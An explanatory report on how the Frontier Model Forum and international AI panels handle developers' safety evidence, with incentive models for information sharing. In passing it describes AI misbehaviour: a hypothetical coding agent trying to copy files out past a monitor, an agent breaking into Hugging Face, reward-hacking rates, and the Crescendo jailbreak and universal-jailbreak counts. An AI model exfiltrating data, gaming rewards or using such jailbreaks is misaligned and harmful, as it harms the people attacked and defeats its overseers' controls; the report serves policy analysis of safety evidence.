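# Industry consortia as intermediaries for AI developers' safety evidence: the Frontier Model Forum and international panels

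## Who holds the evidence and who asks for it

An AI safety consortium is a body that competing AI companies found, fund and govern to share what they know about the dangers of their own models. The best-known example is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit with six members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six are frontier developers, meaning companies that build AI models that are among the most capable of the day. The members have agreed to share certain safety findings with one another, and the findings they accumulate this way form a pool.

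International panels, which are groups of experts who assess AI for many governments at once, are outside the pool. They build no frontier models, so they need evidence that the companies hold, and the companies have reasons to keep some of it. A consortium could give panels evidence that no firm would release by itself, but it could also make it easier for firms to keep that evidence among themselves. As of October 2026, no publicly known arrangement gives a panel the FMF's pooled findings, so any prediction of which would happen has to rely on the FMF's published terms, the incidents of 2026, and the experience of industries that have pooled safety evidence for longer.

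### What only developers can see

Anyone can pay for access to a commercial model and test it, and many researchers do, but four kinds of evidence are mostly unavailable to them.

The plainest kind of evidence is the result of a company's own tests. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a group of partner organizations because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), such preview models found many unknown software flaws within a few weeks of testing. One flaw had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. People without access to the model could not have repeated that test.

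Misuse data is what a company learns from running the service: who asks the model for what. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note, it is security analyses by AI companies that indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. An outsider may see the attack. The accounts and the prompts are on the company's servers. (With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer cannot see them either.)

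A near miss is an event in which something goes wrong but no harm follows. In an invented example, a coding agent working inside an AI company tries to copy files to an outside server, and a monitoring program blocks it. No customer notices and there is no victim to complain, so the only trace is a line in the company's log.

Developers also hold results from tests run with safeguards switched off. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That result concerned the models without the extra safeguards, and someone who questions the released product learns little about what the model can do without them.

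### Two panels and their powers

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is the United Nations' standing scientific body on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The members serve in a personal capacity and elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace laureate. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on July 1, 2026, after about a month and a half of writing. According to the report's web page, the panel will also publish shorter thematic briefs and a further annual report in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027. The Indian Express expects the annual report to be more comprehensive.

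The panel cannot demand data, because no clause in its mandate obliges companies to answer its questions. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel produces assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and its members may consult outside experts informally. The resolution mentions the private sector by name once, in a paragraph encouraging it and other donors to support the panel's work, including through voluntary contributions. The mandate also covers only the non-military domain, which the panel reads as excluding chemical and biological misuse where it involves military matters. Evidence on such misuse is some of the most sensitive that developers have.

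At the launch, a Canadian reporter asked whether technology companies seemed willing to work with the panel, and what it would do if they were not. According to the UN's automatic transcript, Ressa answered that the panel can give the facts, and that if governments fail to act, the matter goes to their citizens. Neither co-chair described a way to get evidence from a company that doesn't want to share it.

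The *International AI Safety Report* is the older project. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the second edition appeared in February 2026. Bengio chairs this one too. More than 100 experts contributed, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The report covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability, a narrower scope than the UN panel's. It is also a synthesis of existing research, and its published account of its process describes no power to compel evidence. The industry reviewers for 2026 include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, each listed under its own name, but not the FMF. Reviewing a draft lets a company correct what the writers already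 have, without obliging it to add anything.

The UN panel writes that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share" and that, without rigorous outside assessment of the kind that medicines and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. It adds that companies set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, with no external verification. The CADE Project's summary of the February report, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, lists among its findings that developers often keep proprietary control over key information. The two reports are not fully independent sources, because the UN panel's sentence about goodwill cites the *International AI Safety Report*, and the same man chaired one and co-chaired the other.

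A panel's standards of proof make the shortage worse. After an expert meeting it held with Oxford's Martin School, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) concluded that scientific rigor calls for peer-reviewed research, and that this requirement excludes the most current information, which is proprietary. The need for consensus has a similar effect. Ressa called the preliminary report "the minimum we all agree on" and said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence. A finding that only one company can substantiate will rarely meet that standard, however important it is.

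### The criticism from Umeå

A week after the launch, five researchers at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden turned the panel's warning against the panel. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the report treats developers' assessments of their own systems as a structural weakness, and then rests its claims about capability heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". They do not ask the panel to throw that evidence away. Their complaint is that it never explains how it corrects for the source. (One of the five, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so this is hardly hostility to the idea.)

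The "developer-adjacent" charge fits some passages better than others. The box on Mythos credits AI models with finding flaws in OpenBSD and in the video software FFmpeg, and with building reliable exploits from already public flaws in the Linux kernel. It gives no separate reference for any of the three. The same box reports that the makers of the Firefox browser made 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. That number is an outside check, because it comes from Mozilla, which wrote the faulty code and had to repair it. The estimates of how fast AI agents are improving come from METR, a non-profit evaluator that sells no models. Calling these estimates "developer-adjacent" groups them with company announcements, which seems too coarse.

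The panel does not seem to have replied in public. Its co-chairs had already accepted much of the criticism at the launch, where Bengio called for more investment in studies outside the leading companies and Ressa called for independent access to measure what the systems do. The panel also has a partial defense, because its mandate only lets it synthesize existing research, and it cannot control who wrote that research. But the Umeå group's main request would take little effort to meet. The group wants the panel to publish its method for weighing evidence, along with records of its deliberations and of the evidence people submit. Until the panel does something like this, readers cannot tell how much more weight it would give a finding that came through a consortium rather than directly from the firm.

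### How a finding could reach a panel

A developer can get its safety evidence to a panel in four ways. The first is to publish it, which is how most of the company evidence in both reports got there. The panel can then cite the finding and anyone can criticize it, but the company chooses the wording.

A company can also hand material over in confidence. The UN panel's right to consult informally leaves room for this, but there is no public sign that a company has done it. The nearest working example involves an evaluator, METR. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents for a review of its report on sabotage risk and answered METR's written and spoken questions. METR could then vouch for what it had seen. A panel would find this harder because its authority rests on references that readers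 can follow. Tucker and colleagues also want submissions made public, which would deter companies from sharing documents they would only provide in confidence.

Evidence can also reach international panels through a government institute. The UK's institute tests frontier models and helps run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, so the people who see confidential results are organizationally close to those who assemble the public synthesis. What the institute may pass on still depends on its terms with the company and on its own government.

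The last route is the consortium. Each firm decides what evidence to share with the other members, who then decide, jointly or under a rule they have adopted, what to release outside the group. The United Nations report includes the FMF in a list of venues where developers, governments and scientists talk, and calls every venue on that list "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

These routes carry both information sharing and incident reporting. Information sharing is a voluntary, continuing exchange of safety knowledge, usually among peers. Incident reporting is notifying an authority that a defined event has happened, and it is usually required by law. The European Union, for example, will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The developer of the blocked coding agent might well describe the pattern to other developers so that they can watch for it, but an authority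 probably wouldn't hear of it, since nothing serious happened. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) attributes different benefits to the two activities. Developers who learn of a risk from one another can revise their own safety policies, whereas reporting to outsiders lets experts verify a company's claims and exposes the company to scrutiny. A consortium is built to help developers learn from one another, while a panel mostly seeks verification and scrutiny.

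### Two expectations of a consortium

One hope is that a consortium will make firms more willing to share evidence. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives an early version of this argument, in which institutions can help developers exchange lessons and show one another that they respect common norms, which helps prevent a race to the bottom on safety. By the same reasoning, a firm that would never publish a failure might tell a few peers on a panel under agreed terms, and the panel could later release an account that names nobody.

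A consortium might also be expected to screen out unfavorable evidence. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) observes that a failed safety test can hurt a company's reputation, so companies have an incentive to make their tests too easy. Outside evaluators may have the same incentive if companies prefer to work with lenient ones. The incentive should be stronger for a consortium, because the companies also fund and govern it. The evidence most at risk of being screened out would be stress tests that reveal weak safeguards, which *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* singles out.

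Both could be true at once, at different doors. Suppose that, with no consortium, a firm would let a panel see an unwelcome finding with probability *a*. Once a consortium exists, the firm's own willingness becomes *b*, it gives the finding to the pool with probability *c*, and the pool releases what it holds with probability *d*. Treating the two channels as independent, the consortium helps the panel only if

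*b* + (1 − *b*)*cd* > *a*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 10%, *c* is 60% and *d* is 10%. If the firm's chance of telling the panel directly (*b*) stays at 10%, the panel's chance of learning of a finding rises to 15.4%. If *b* drops to 3% because the firm starts to feel that telling the consortium is enough, the panel's chance falls to 8.8%, even though the firm is now about six times as likely to tell somebody as it once was to tell the panel. These figures treat the two routes as independent, which overstates the consortium's contribution, because the findings a firm would pool are probably often those it would have disclosed anyway. An active pool is therefore little evidence that the panel is better informed. That depends on the release rule, which sets *d*, and on whether firms use the pool as a reason to say less elsewhere.

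A finding that embarrasses a member would support the hopeful view if it reached a government or panel through the consortium and had not come out any other way. Several such findings would be stronger evidence, as would a rule that lets the consortium release a finding over the objection of the firm it concerns. Evidence for screening would be a record of releases that describe many definitions and methods but no failures, or firms that decline to answer direct questions by citing their membership.

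A consortium's silence is almost no evidence either way, because outsiders can't distinguish a consortium that has no findings from one that keeps them secret. Findings may also be withheld for reasons other than screening. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) recommends that developers tell one another promptly about unexpected alignment problems, meaning cases where a model acts against its makers' intentions. But it also warns that test results can spread dangerous knowledge, and that a company which learns it is behind may cut safety work to catch up. The most informative cases are therefore events that the public learned of some other way, through a victim or a regulator, because people can then ask whether the consortium already knew and whom it told.

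## What the Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share

Nearly everything outsiders know about the FMF's pool comes from the FMF itself: a few web pages, an eight-page brief and its director's testimony to the US Congress. These sources are fairly clear about what members may share and what recipients may do with it, but much less clear about who, if anyone, can agree to release pooled information to a non-member, such as a government or a panel.

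### Who runs the FMF

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) was founded in July 2023 to set up secure channels through which companies, governments and other "relevant stakeholders" could exchange information about AI safety. It is a 501(c)(6), the class of American non-profit that covers trade associations and chambers of commerce. US law lets such organizations lobby, but the FMF has chosen to have a policy against it. According to the September 2026 version of its *Our mission*, member firms' fees fund the organization, and an operating board of member representatives oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole.

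*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a US House subcommittee in June, has the latest complete list of members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *AI jailbreak* (Kumari), a November explainer in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, names four of these members and no new ones, which is weak evidence that the list is still current.

The founders planned for some outside influence, promising in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* to set up an advisory board "drawing from a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" within months. A 2024 version of the Forum's mission page still said that a global advisory board would inform its work. By September 2026 the page no longer included that sentence, and the governance section mentioned only the director and the operating board. If the operating board decides which pooled information is released beyond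 the members, everyone who votes represents a company that may have a stake in the decision.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) *Membership*, a company that wants to join must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that such models carry risks, and be willing to contribute. For membership purposes, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer eight months behind the leaders can therefore still qualify, and the FMF says it chose this definition to bring in more companies.

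The FMF has views on disclosure despite its policy against lobbying. Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures, but he then advised policymakers to strengthen existing information channels "rather than creating entirely new channels" and to clarify when information that firms volunteer to an agency could become public. Both suggestions are defensible, and both would leave firms with considerable control over what is disclosed.

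### The agreement of March 2025

The FMF took about a year to write the agreement, working with its members' experts and lawyers to settle its scope and legal protections. In March 2025 it announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that every member had signed. Meserole calls it a "side agreement", which suggests that firms sign it separately from joining. The FMF's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, describes it as a voluntary agreement that "enables signatories to share". The published description mentions no obligation to contribute any particular finding.

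Members may share three kinds of information. "Vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws" are defects that compromise a model's safety or security. The FMF's examples are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), adversarial inputs (inputs crafted to make it misbehave) and data poisoning (tampering with the data it learns from). "Threats" are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a frontier model or manipulate it, so members can share who is attacking, how, and what technical traces they leave. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy.

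The agreement's definition of threats covers attacks on models, but much of the misuse that developers see involves people using models to carry out attacks. A criminal who gets a chatbot to write ransomware is not obviously attacking the chatbot. Any jailbreak he used would count as a vulnerability, and the quality of the ransomware might count as a capability of concern, but a pattern of ordinary criminal use does not clearly fit any category. The firms may interpret the definition broadly. Even before the agreement, the FMF helped notify researchers at other companies about OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, which cover this kind of misuse.

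It is less clear whether the agreement covers near misses. The blocked coding agent, for example, showed something about what models do unasked. The capabilities of concern include "model autonomy", but a capability is what a model is able to do, and one blocked attempt may reveal little about that. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues that voluntary channels suit near misses and warning signs better than mandatory reporting does, so the FMF presumably wants members to share them. But none of the three definitions mentions near misses, and a firm that prefers not to share its logs could argue that they fall outside the agreement.

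The FMF deliberately seeks only information specific to frontier AI and its most serious risks. It argues that this narrow scope brings together the teams working on those problems and keeps them participating. That is sensible for an exchange between engineers, but even a complete copy of the shared information would leave out many of the subjects an international panel has to assess, such as the effects of AI on work or on children.

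### What a recipient may do with a finding

The FMF's brief describes nine permitted uses of shared information. Five concern a member's own defenses. A member may use the information to detect threats, monitor its systems for misuse, find and repair its own weaknesses, strengthen safeguards against known attacks, and prepare for incidents. Two concern building and testing models. A member may change how it trains a model, for instance by generating synthetic data that closes a known safety gap, and may design evaluations such as benchmarks and red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker. The other two uses are writing internal policies and compliance procedures, and safety research, which according to the brief can "enable independent capability and safety evaluations".

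If one member shares a jailbreak that gets past its safeguards on biology, a second member may try it on its own models, train a filter against it, add it to an internal benchmark and rewrite a policy. The nine uses cover all of this, but none clearly covers telling a government institute that the first member's model failed.

The phrase about independent evaluations is the part of the list that comes closest to letting members share findings with outsiders. On a generous reading, a member could give a pooled finding to an outside evaluator who needs it to test models. On a narrower reading, a member may use the finding in research that later helps outsiders, such as a public benchmark. The rest of the list favors the narrower reading, because most entries describe work inside the recipient's own organization and several limit it to safety or security purposes. Even on the generous reading,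 the evaluator's terms would decide whether a panel ever saw the finding.

The list of uses does not cover disclosure, however, and the full text of the agreement is not public. Confidentiality agreements often have a separate clause allowing disclosure, for example when the contributor consents or a court orders it, and the FMF's agreement may have one too. In its 2025 announcement, the FMF described the sharing as "restricted to FMF member firms", and its brief limits recipients to the defined uses. Under the published terms alone, a member would have no basis for passing another member's finding to a government or a panel.

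The published terms don't stop a firm from telling others about its own findings. According to Meserole, many frontier developers already have their own voluntary channels with the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. A panel is therefore still most likely to learn of a discovery from the company that made it. The other members might have less reason to keep it quiet, but they seem to have no permission to disclose it.

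The FMF also says that its infrastructure protects intellectual property and ensures compliance with antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, but it has not explained how. The restriction of several uses to safety and security probably helps protect intellectual property, since a firm would be more willing to describe its safeguards if rivals may not use the description to improve their products. The FMF's own updates are confident about antitrust compliance, which is slightly at odds with Meserole's request in June 2026 for clearer guidance about what security information firms may exchange. He particularly wanted guidance on adversarial distillation, the unauthorized copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. A likely explanation is that the lawyers are comfortable with sharing information about jailbreaks but uneasy about information closer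 to the companies' commercial interests.

### What members have shared so far

In its February 2026 update, the FMF reported that its members had "successfully shared the covered information". Its examples included security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF also said it had used the agreement to develop materials on dual-use prompts, which are biology or cybersecurity requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The materials include documents on emerging practice for how models should respond, and datasets for testing the models. In May, the FMF added that the first year of sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements at its member firms.

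The examples the FMF has given are mostly about defense. None involves a capability of concern, such as one firm warning the others that a model in training had become much better at designing pathogens. Members may well have exchanged such warnings, since the FMF says it can't publish everything it holds because some of the information could do harm. But panels most need capability findings, which are the shared information the public knows least about.

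The FMF doesn't publish how many findings members have shared, which firms contributed them, or how often a firm declined to share something that others requested. Its public account is consistent with six companies exchanging hundreds of findings a month, or with two companies exchanging jailbreaks while the other four only receive them. Yearly totals for each of the three categories, along with the number of firms that contributed at least once, would rule out one of these possibilities and need not reveal dangerous details. Figures on refusals would be more sensitive, but without them outsiders can't tell whether the firms share their most awkward findings or only the convenient ones.

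### Plans for other companies and for governments

The FMF intends to extend the pool beyond six firms. In February 2026 it said it would pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It also planned to set up more channels among industry, governments and others "as needed", and to distribute tools too sensitive for general publication. By May it was "working to expand" the sharing model to other frontier companies and to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners". It gave no dates for these plans and did not say under what conditions a government would receive anything.

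The plans for companies are further along than those for governments. Neither document mentions an international panel, though panels could perhaps count as "relevant stakeholders" under the founding mandate. By the time of the brief, nearly three years after its launch, the FMF had got only as far as sharing among its own members, which it calls a first step.

Sharing the sensitive tools might be an easier way to provide sources for a panel than sharing test results. If the FMF gave its dual-use prompt datasets to a government institute, the institute could run them against any model it can access and report what it found. The institute would own those findings, and no member would have to release its own test results. Outsiders would still not have members' results on unreleased models.

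Governments may collect safety evidence without waiting for the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The FMF said in slides for a May 2026 workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October a new US government body, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on AI risk and started work on mechanisms for reporting incidents. If that work succeeds, the US government will have a source of evidence that does not depend on the FMF's consent. An international panel would still need the United States to share that evidence.

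### What the FMF publishes

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) mostly publishes issue briefs, technical reports and comments on other bodies' proposals. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the controls that members use or are researching against weapons, cyber and autonomy risks, and the known limitations of those controls. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) covers the policies in which companies set the capability levels that call for extra safeguards. Both are useful to panel members who want to know how companies approach a problem, and the mitigations report discusses limitations more candidly than a product announcement would.

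Pooled findings did not visibly inform Meserole's testimony to the subcommittee. He said he had joined the FMF because he believed the public and policymakers would need trusted channels for information about frontier capabilities. He then argued that the hacking abilities of the newest models continued an existing trend. He cited an AI-based agent that found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, in 2024. In spring 2025, researchers in Berkeley used the leading models of the time to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and that summer Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found about 20. All of this evidence was already public, as are the sources in his footnotes. He may have chosen public sources so that lawmakers could check them.

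The FMF's newest product, a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, gives developers a shared method but not shared results. The first version was released in November 2026. According to Kumari, the scale is meant to give developers a common measure of attempts to get around a model's cybersecurity safeguards, so that they can see which weaknesses need attention. One jailbreak technique, Crescendo, starts with harmless questions and steers the model step by step towards restricted content. Microsoft, which identified the technique, said it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

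The scale has four components, each scored from 0 to 3, including how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. The baseline for the scores shifts over time, so ratings from 2026 and 2028 will not be directly comparable. The FMF invited comments until December 21 and said the scale was not yet ready for use.

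(One member had tried something similar first. Anthropic had published an early draft of its own severity scale, which it developed with partners in Project Glasswing, its program for giving defenders access to strong cyber models.)

A panel can see from the scale which features of a jailbreak the developers consider important, and could use it to ask a company precise questions, such as how many jailbreaks with the top score for capability the company found last year and how long each took to fix. Panel members could also rate publicly known jailbreaks themselves and compare their scores with a developer's. The FMF asked for comments, so outsiders could object to the method before it was final.

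A panel would not learn from the scale how many jailbreaks the members have found, which models they affected or whether anyone used them. CVSS became valuable to outsiders partly through public databases that list individual software flaws with their scores, and the FMF has announced no such register for jailbreaks. If members share scores only with each other, the scale will help them compare findings, but a panel will know how the scale works without seeing any scores. Detailed entries in a register could teach others the attacks, but a register could leave out the prompt and still list the score, the affected model and the date of the fix.

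### The developers outside

A panel that obtained the whole pool would still have evidence from only six companies, all of them American. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published policies for managing the risks of frontier models by December 2025. They are the six FMF members, xAI, Nvidia, the coding company Magic, Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. No Chinese company is on the list, although DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all develop capable models that anyone can download.

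A July 2026 test provides the best evidence of what members' information alone leaves out. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, then ran them against four leading models in five areas of risk. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

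| Model | Developer | FMF member | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | no | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | yes | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | yes | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | yes | 0 | over $14,200 |

If the three members in this test had pooled all their information, the pool would have contained 249 of the 697 universal jailbreaks (36%) and nothing on the model that was cheapest to break. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that the security of the field depends heavily on its weakest reachable models, because someone refused by one model can turn to another. On that view, the missing company matters more than its market share suggests.

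The same table suggests that membership is not a reliable sign of good safeguards. Google sits on the FMF's board, but its model's result was far closer to xAI's than to Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The method was also basic, so the two zeros show only that these particular attacks failed.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from December 2026 that point the same way, based on 17 benchmarks from the security company Gray Swan. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Two newer Google models did best on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in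 material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for an open Nvidia model. Differences between models from a single member can be as large as those between members and outsiders, and an average over the pool would hide both.

These comparisons were possible without a consortium. Outside researchers can test open-weight models, with the safeguards removed if necessary, so a panel can learn a lot about the abilities of Chinese open models without their makers' help. It can't test xAI's closed models before release, or read any developer's internal logs, without the company's help. The coverage gap therefore matters most for evidence that only a developer can see, because a consortium can't collect that evidence from companies that don't belong to it.

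Some of the missing evidence is public. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) assesses several frontier risks. For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in its "yellow zone", a warning level below the one it considers intolerable, and it said that stronger claims would need more detailed study. A panel can cite and criticize this document, but not anything in the FMF's pool. A UN panel would also have a diplomatic reason to want it, since other governments could easily dismiss a global assessment that drew its confidential evidence only from American companies.

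Some companies outside the FMF have formed their own group. According to Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 with 37 founding members, including Naver, SpaceX and Microsoft but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The alliance builds and shares open-source security tools, and says it will work to fix and disclose vulnerabilities. The launch came days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had analyzed the intrusion with a Chinese open-weight model because the guardrails on leading American models blocked the work. Microsoft is the only FMF member among the alliance's founders, so it may be the only company able to compare what the two groups know.

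## Why a firm may give a pool what it would not publish

A developer that finds a fault in its own model can publish it, pass it to its consortium or tell nobody. Publishing puts the company's name on the fault, whereas a pool may let the other members have the finding without learning whose it is. That difference can change the firm's decision, and a simple inequality shows when. The firm shares if

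*B* > *aL* + *C*.

*B* is the value of what the other members give in return. The letter *a* now stands for the chance of attribution, meaning that somebody works out which firm an anonymized finding came from. *L* is the firm's loss if that happens, for example from customers leaving or a regulator's inquiry. *C* is the competitive value that rivals gain from the finding whether or not they know its source.

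Suppose, with invented numbers, that *L* is 100, *C* is 10 and *B* is 20. A reader who knows only that one of six members supplied the finding has a one-in-six chance of guessing which. The expected cost of sharing is then 26.7, which is more than 20, so the firm does not share. If the consortium reduces the chance of attribution to 5%, the expected cost falls to 15 and the firm shares. The firm breaks even at a 10% chance, so a consortium of six has to do more than leave the names off.

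Publishing the same finding makes attribution certain, so the cost is at least 110. Rivals can also read a publication without sharing anything in return, so *B* is close to zero. Companies do sometimes publish unwelcome results about their own models, so they must gain something else from it, such as scientific credit or compliance with a law. When a finding offers little of that, the firm may be willing to share it only with the pool.

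The same arithmetic suggests that the pool could fill up with milder findings without any member breaking the agreement. With a 5% chance of attribution, the firm shares any finding whose exposure would mean a loss of less than 200. The loss from a routine jailbreak would be far below that, since every developer has had some, but the loss from a test in which a model sabotaged its overseers' work might exceed it. If members keep only a rough sense of who is generous, an embarrassing finding also brings no more in return than a routine one, which gives the firm even less reason to share it.

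### Lawyers and press staff

The inequality treats a firm as a single decision-maker, but several people usually have to approve a finding about a model's failure before it leaves the company. The researchers may want other labs to know, while the lawyers will think about liability and the press staff about headlines. Reviewers are much more likely to hear about a release they approved that went badly than about one they blocked.

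Reviewers approve sharing through a private channel more easily because the readers are few, include no journalists, and are limited by the agreement in what they may do with the finding. Small differences in each reviewer's willingness compound when all of them must agree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three reviewers decide independently, and that each would approve publication half the time but sharing with the pool 80% of the time. The finding then has a 12.5% chance of being published and a 51% chance of reaching the pool.

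Nobody seems to have tested this, since developers don't publish figures on what their reviewers turn down. If it is right, quick approval is one reason a firm with access to a pool might tell outsiders less, because a researcher who would once have spent months arguing for a public paper may settle for sharing the work with the pool.

### A panel has nothing to trade

One member warns the others about a new attack partly because it expects them to warn it about the next one. An international panel builds no models, so it has no such warnings to offer in return. Passing a finding on to a panel therefore leaves *B* unchanged and increases the risk to the firm that shared it. More people read the finding, including some with the time and motive to identify its source, and being exposed in a report for governments would probably hurt the firm more than being exposed among six rivals.

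If the prospect of onward release raises the chance of attribution from 5% to 12%, the cost in the example rises to 22 and the firm no longer tells the pool. A more generous release rule can therefore leave a panel knowing less. Take again a consortium that receives 60% of unwelcome findings and releases a tenth of them, so a panel sees 6%. If a new rule requires the consortium to release half, but firms respond by sharing only 10% with the consortium, the panel sees 5%.

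The security company Next Generation Software Services reacted this way in January 2003, when it cut its ties with CERT, the government-sponsored center to which companies reported software flaws. The company claimed that CERT had passed its reports to third parties, including potential competitors (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005, *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*).

In the example, another reward worth more than 2 would make up the difference. A regulator could provide one by treating voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor. Public credit is harder to arrange because a firm can receive it only under its own name, which makes attribution certain. The consortium could take the credit on behalf of all its members, but that would reward the firms that disclosed nothing as much as the one that did.

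### Free riding

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models the incentive for firms to withhold what they learn about defending against hackers. In the model, each of two firms chooses how much to spend on security and what fraction of the resulting knowledge to share. A firm's chance of a breach falls as it spends more and as the other firm shares more. Each firm tries to minimize its spending plus the expected cost of a breach.

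In one of their example functions, the chance of a breach is 1/((*x* + 1)(*y* + 1)), where *x* is the firm's own spending and *y* is the part of its partner's spending that it learns from. If a breach costs 100, a firm on its own does best to spend 9, which leaves a 10% chance of a breach and a total expected cost of 19. If two such firms share everything, each spends about 3.6, its chance of a breach drops below 5%, and its total expected cost falls to 8.3. A firm that takes its partner's knowledge and shares nothing has an expected cost of only 5.3, while its partner's is 19 again.

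| Expected cost to firm 1 | Firm 2 shares everything | Firm 2 shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 shares everything | 8.3 | 19 |
| Firm 1 shares nothing | 5.3 | 19 |

Neither firm ever does worse by withholding. The paper's general result is that when each firm is free to choose how much it shares, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything, although both would be better off if both shared. If firm 2 withholds (the right-hand column), firm 1 pays 19 whether or not it shares, so a small reward might be enough to get sharing started. But the model leaves out worries about reputation and rivals, which Gordon and colleagues expect to make the problem worse. They cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified their industry's sharing center.

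Reciprocity can discourage withholding, but only if the partner notices it. If the partner stops sharing with a firm that withholds, the firm saves 3 once and then loses 10.7 in every later round, so withholding would be foolish unless the firm expected the arrangement to end. In the model, each firm knows how much the other shares before it decides what to spend, but no member of an AI consortium can see what another has found and kept to itself. The others would notice a firm that sent nothing, but probably not one that sent fifty jailbreaks and kept back the sabotage test.

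Gordon and colleagues also propose a system of charges. The consortium bills each member for the losses that the others actually suffer, minus the losses they would have expected if everyone had shared and spent the ideal amount. A firm therefore pays for withholding information, and the charges cancel out if everyone does share and spend that amount. The consortium would have to verify each member's losses and know how likely each was to suffer a breach. That is hard for hacking and nearly impossible for AI safety, where the loss may be a harm that hasn't happened yet. They also suggest subsidies tied to how much a firm shares, regulation, and government-subsidized insurance, all with closer auditing of what members report.

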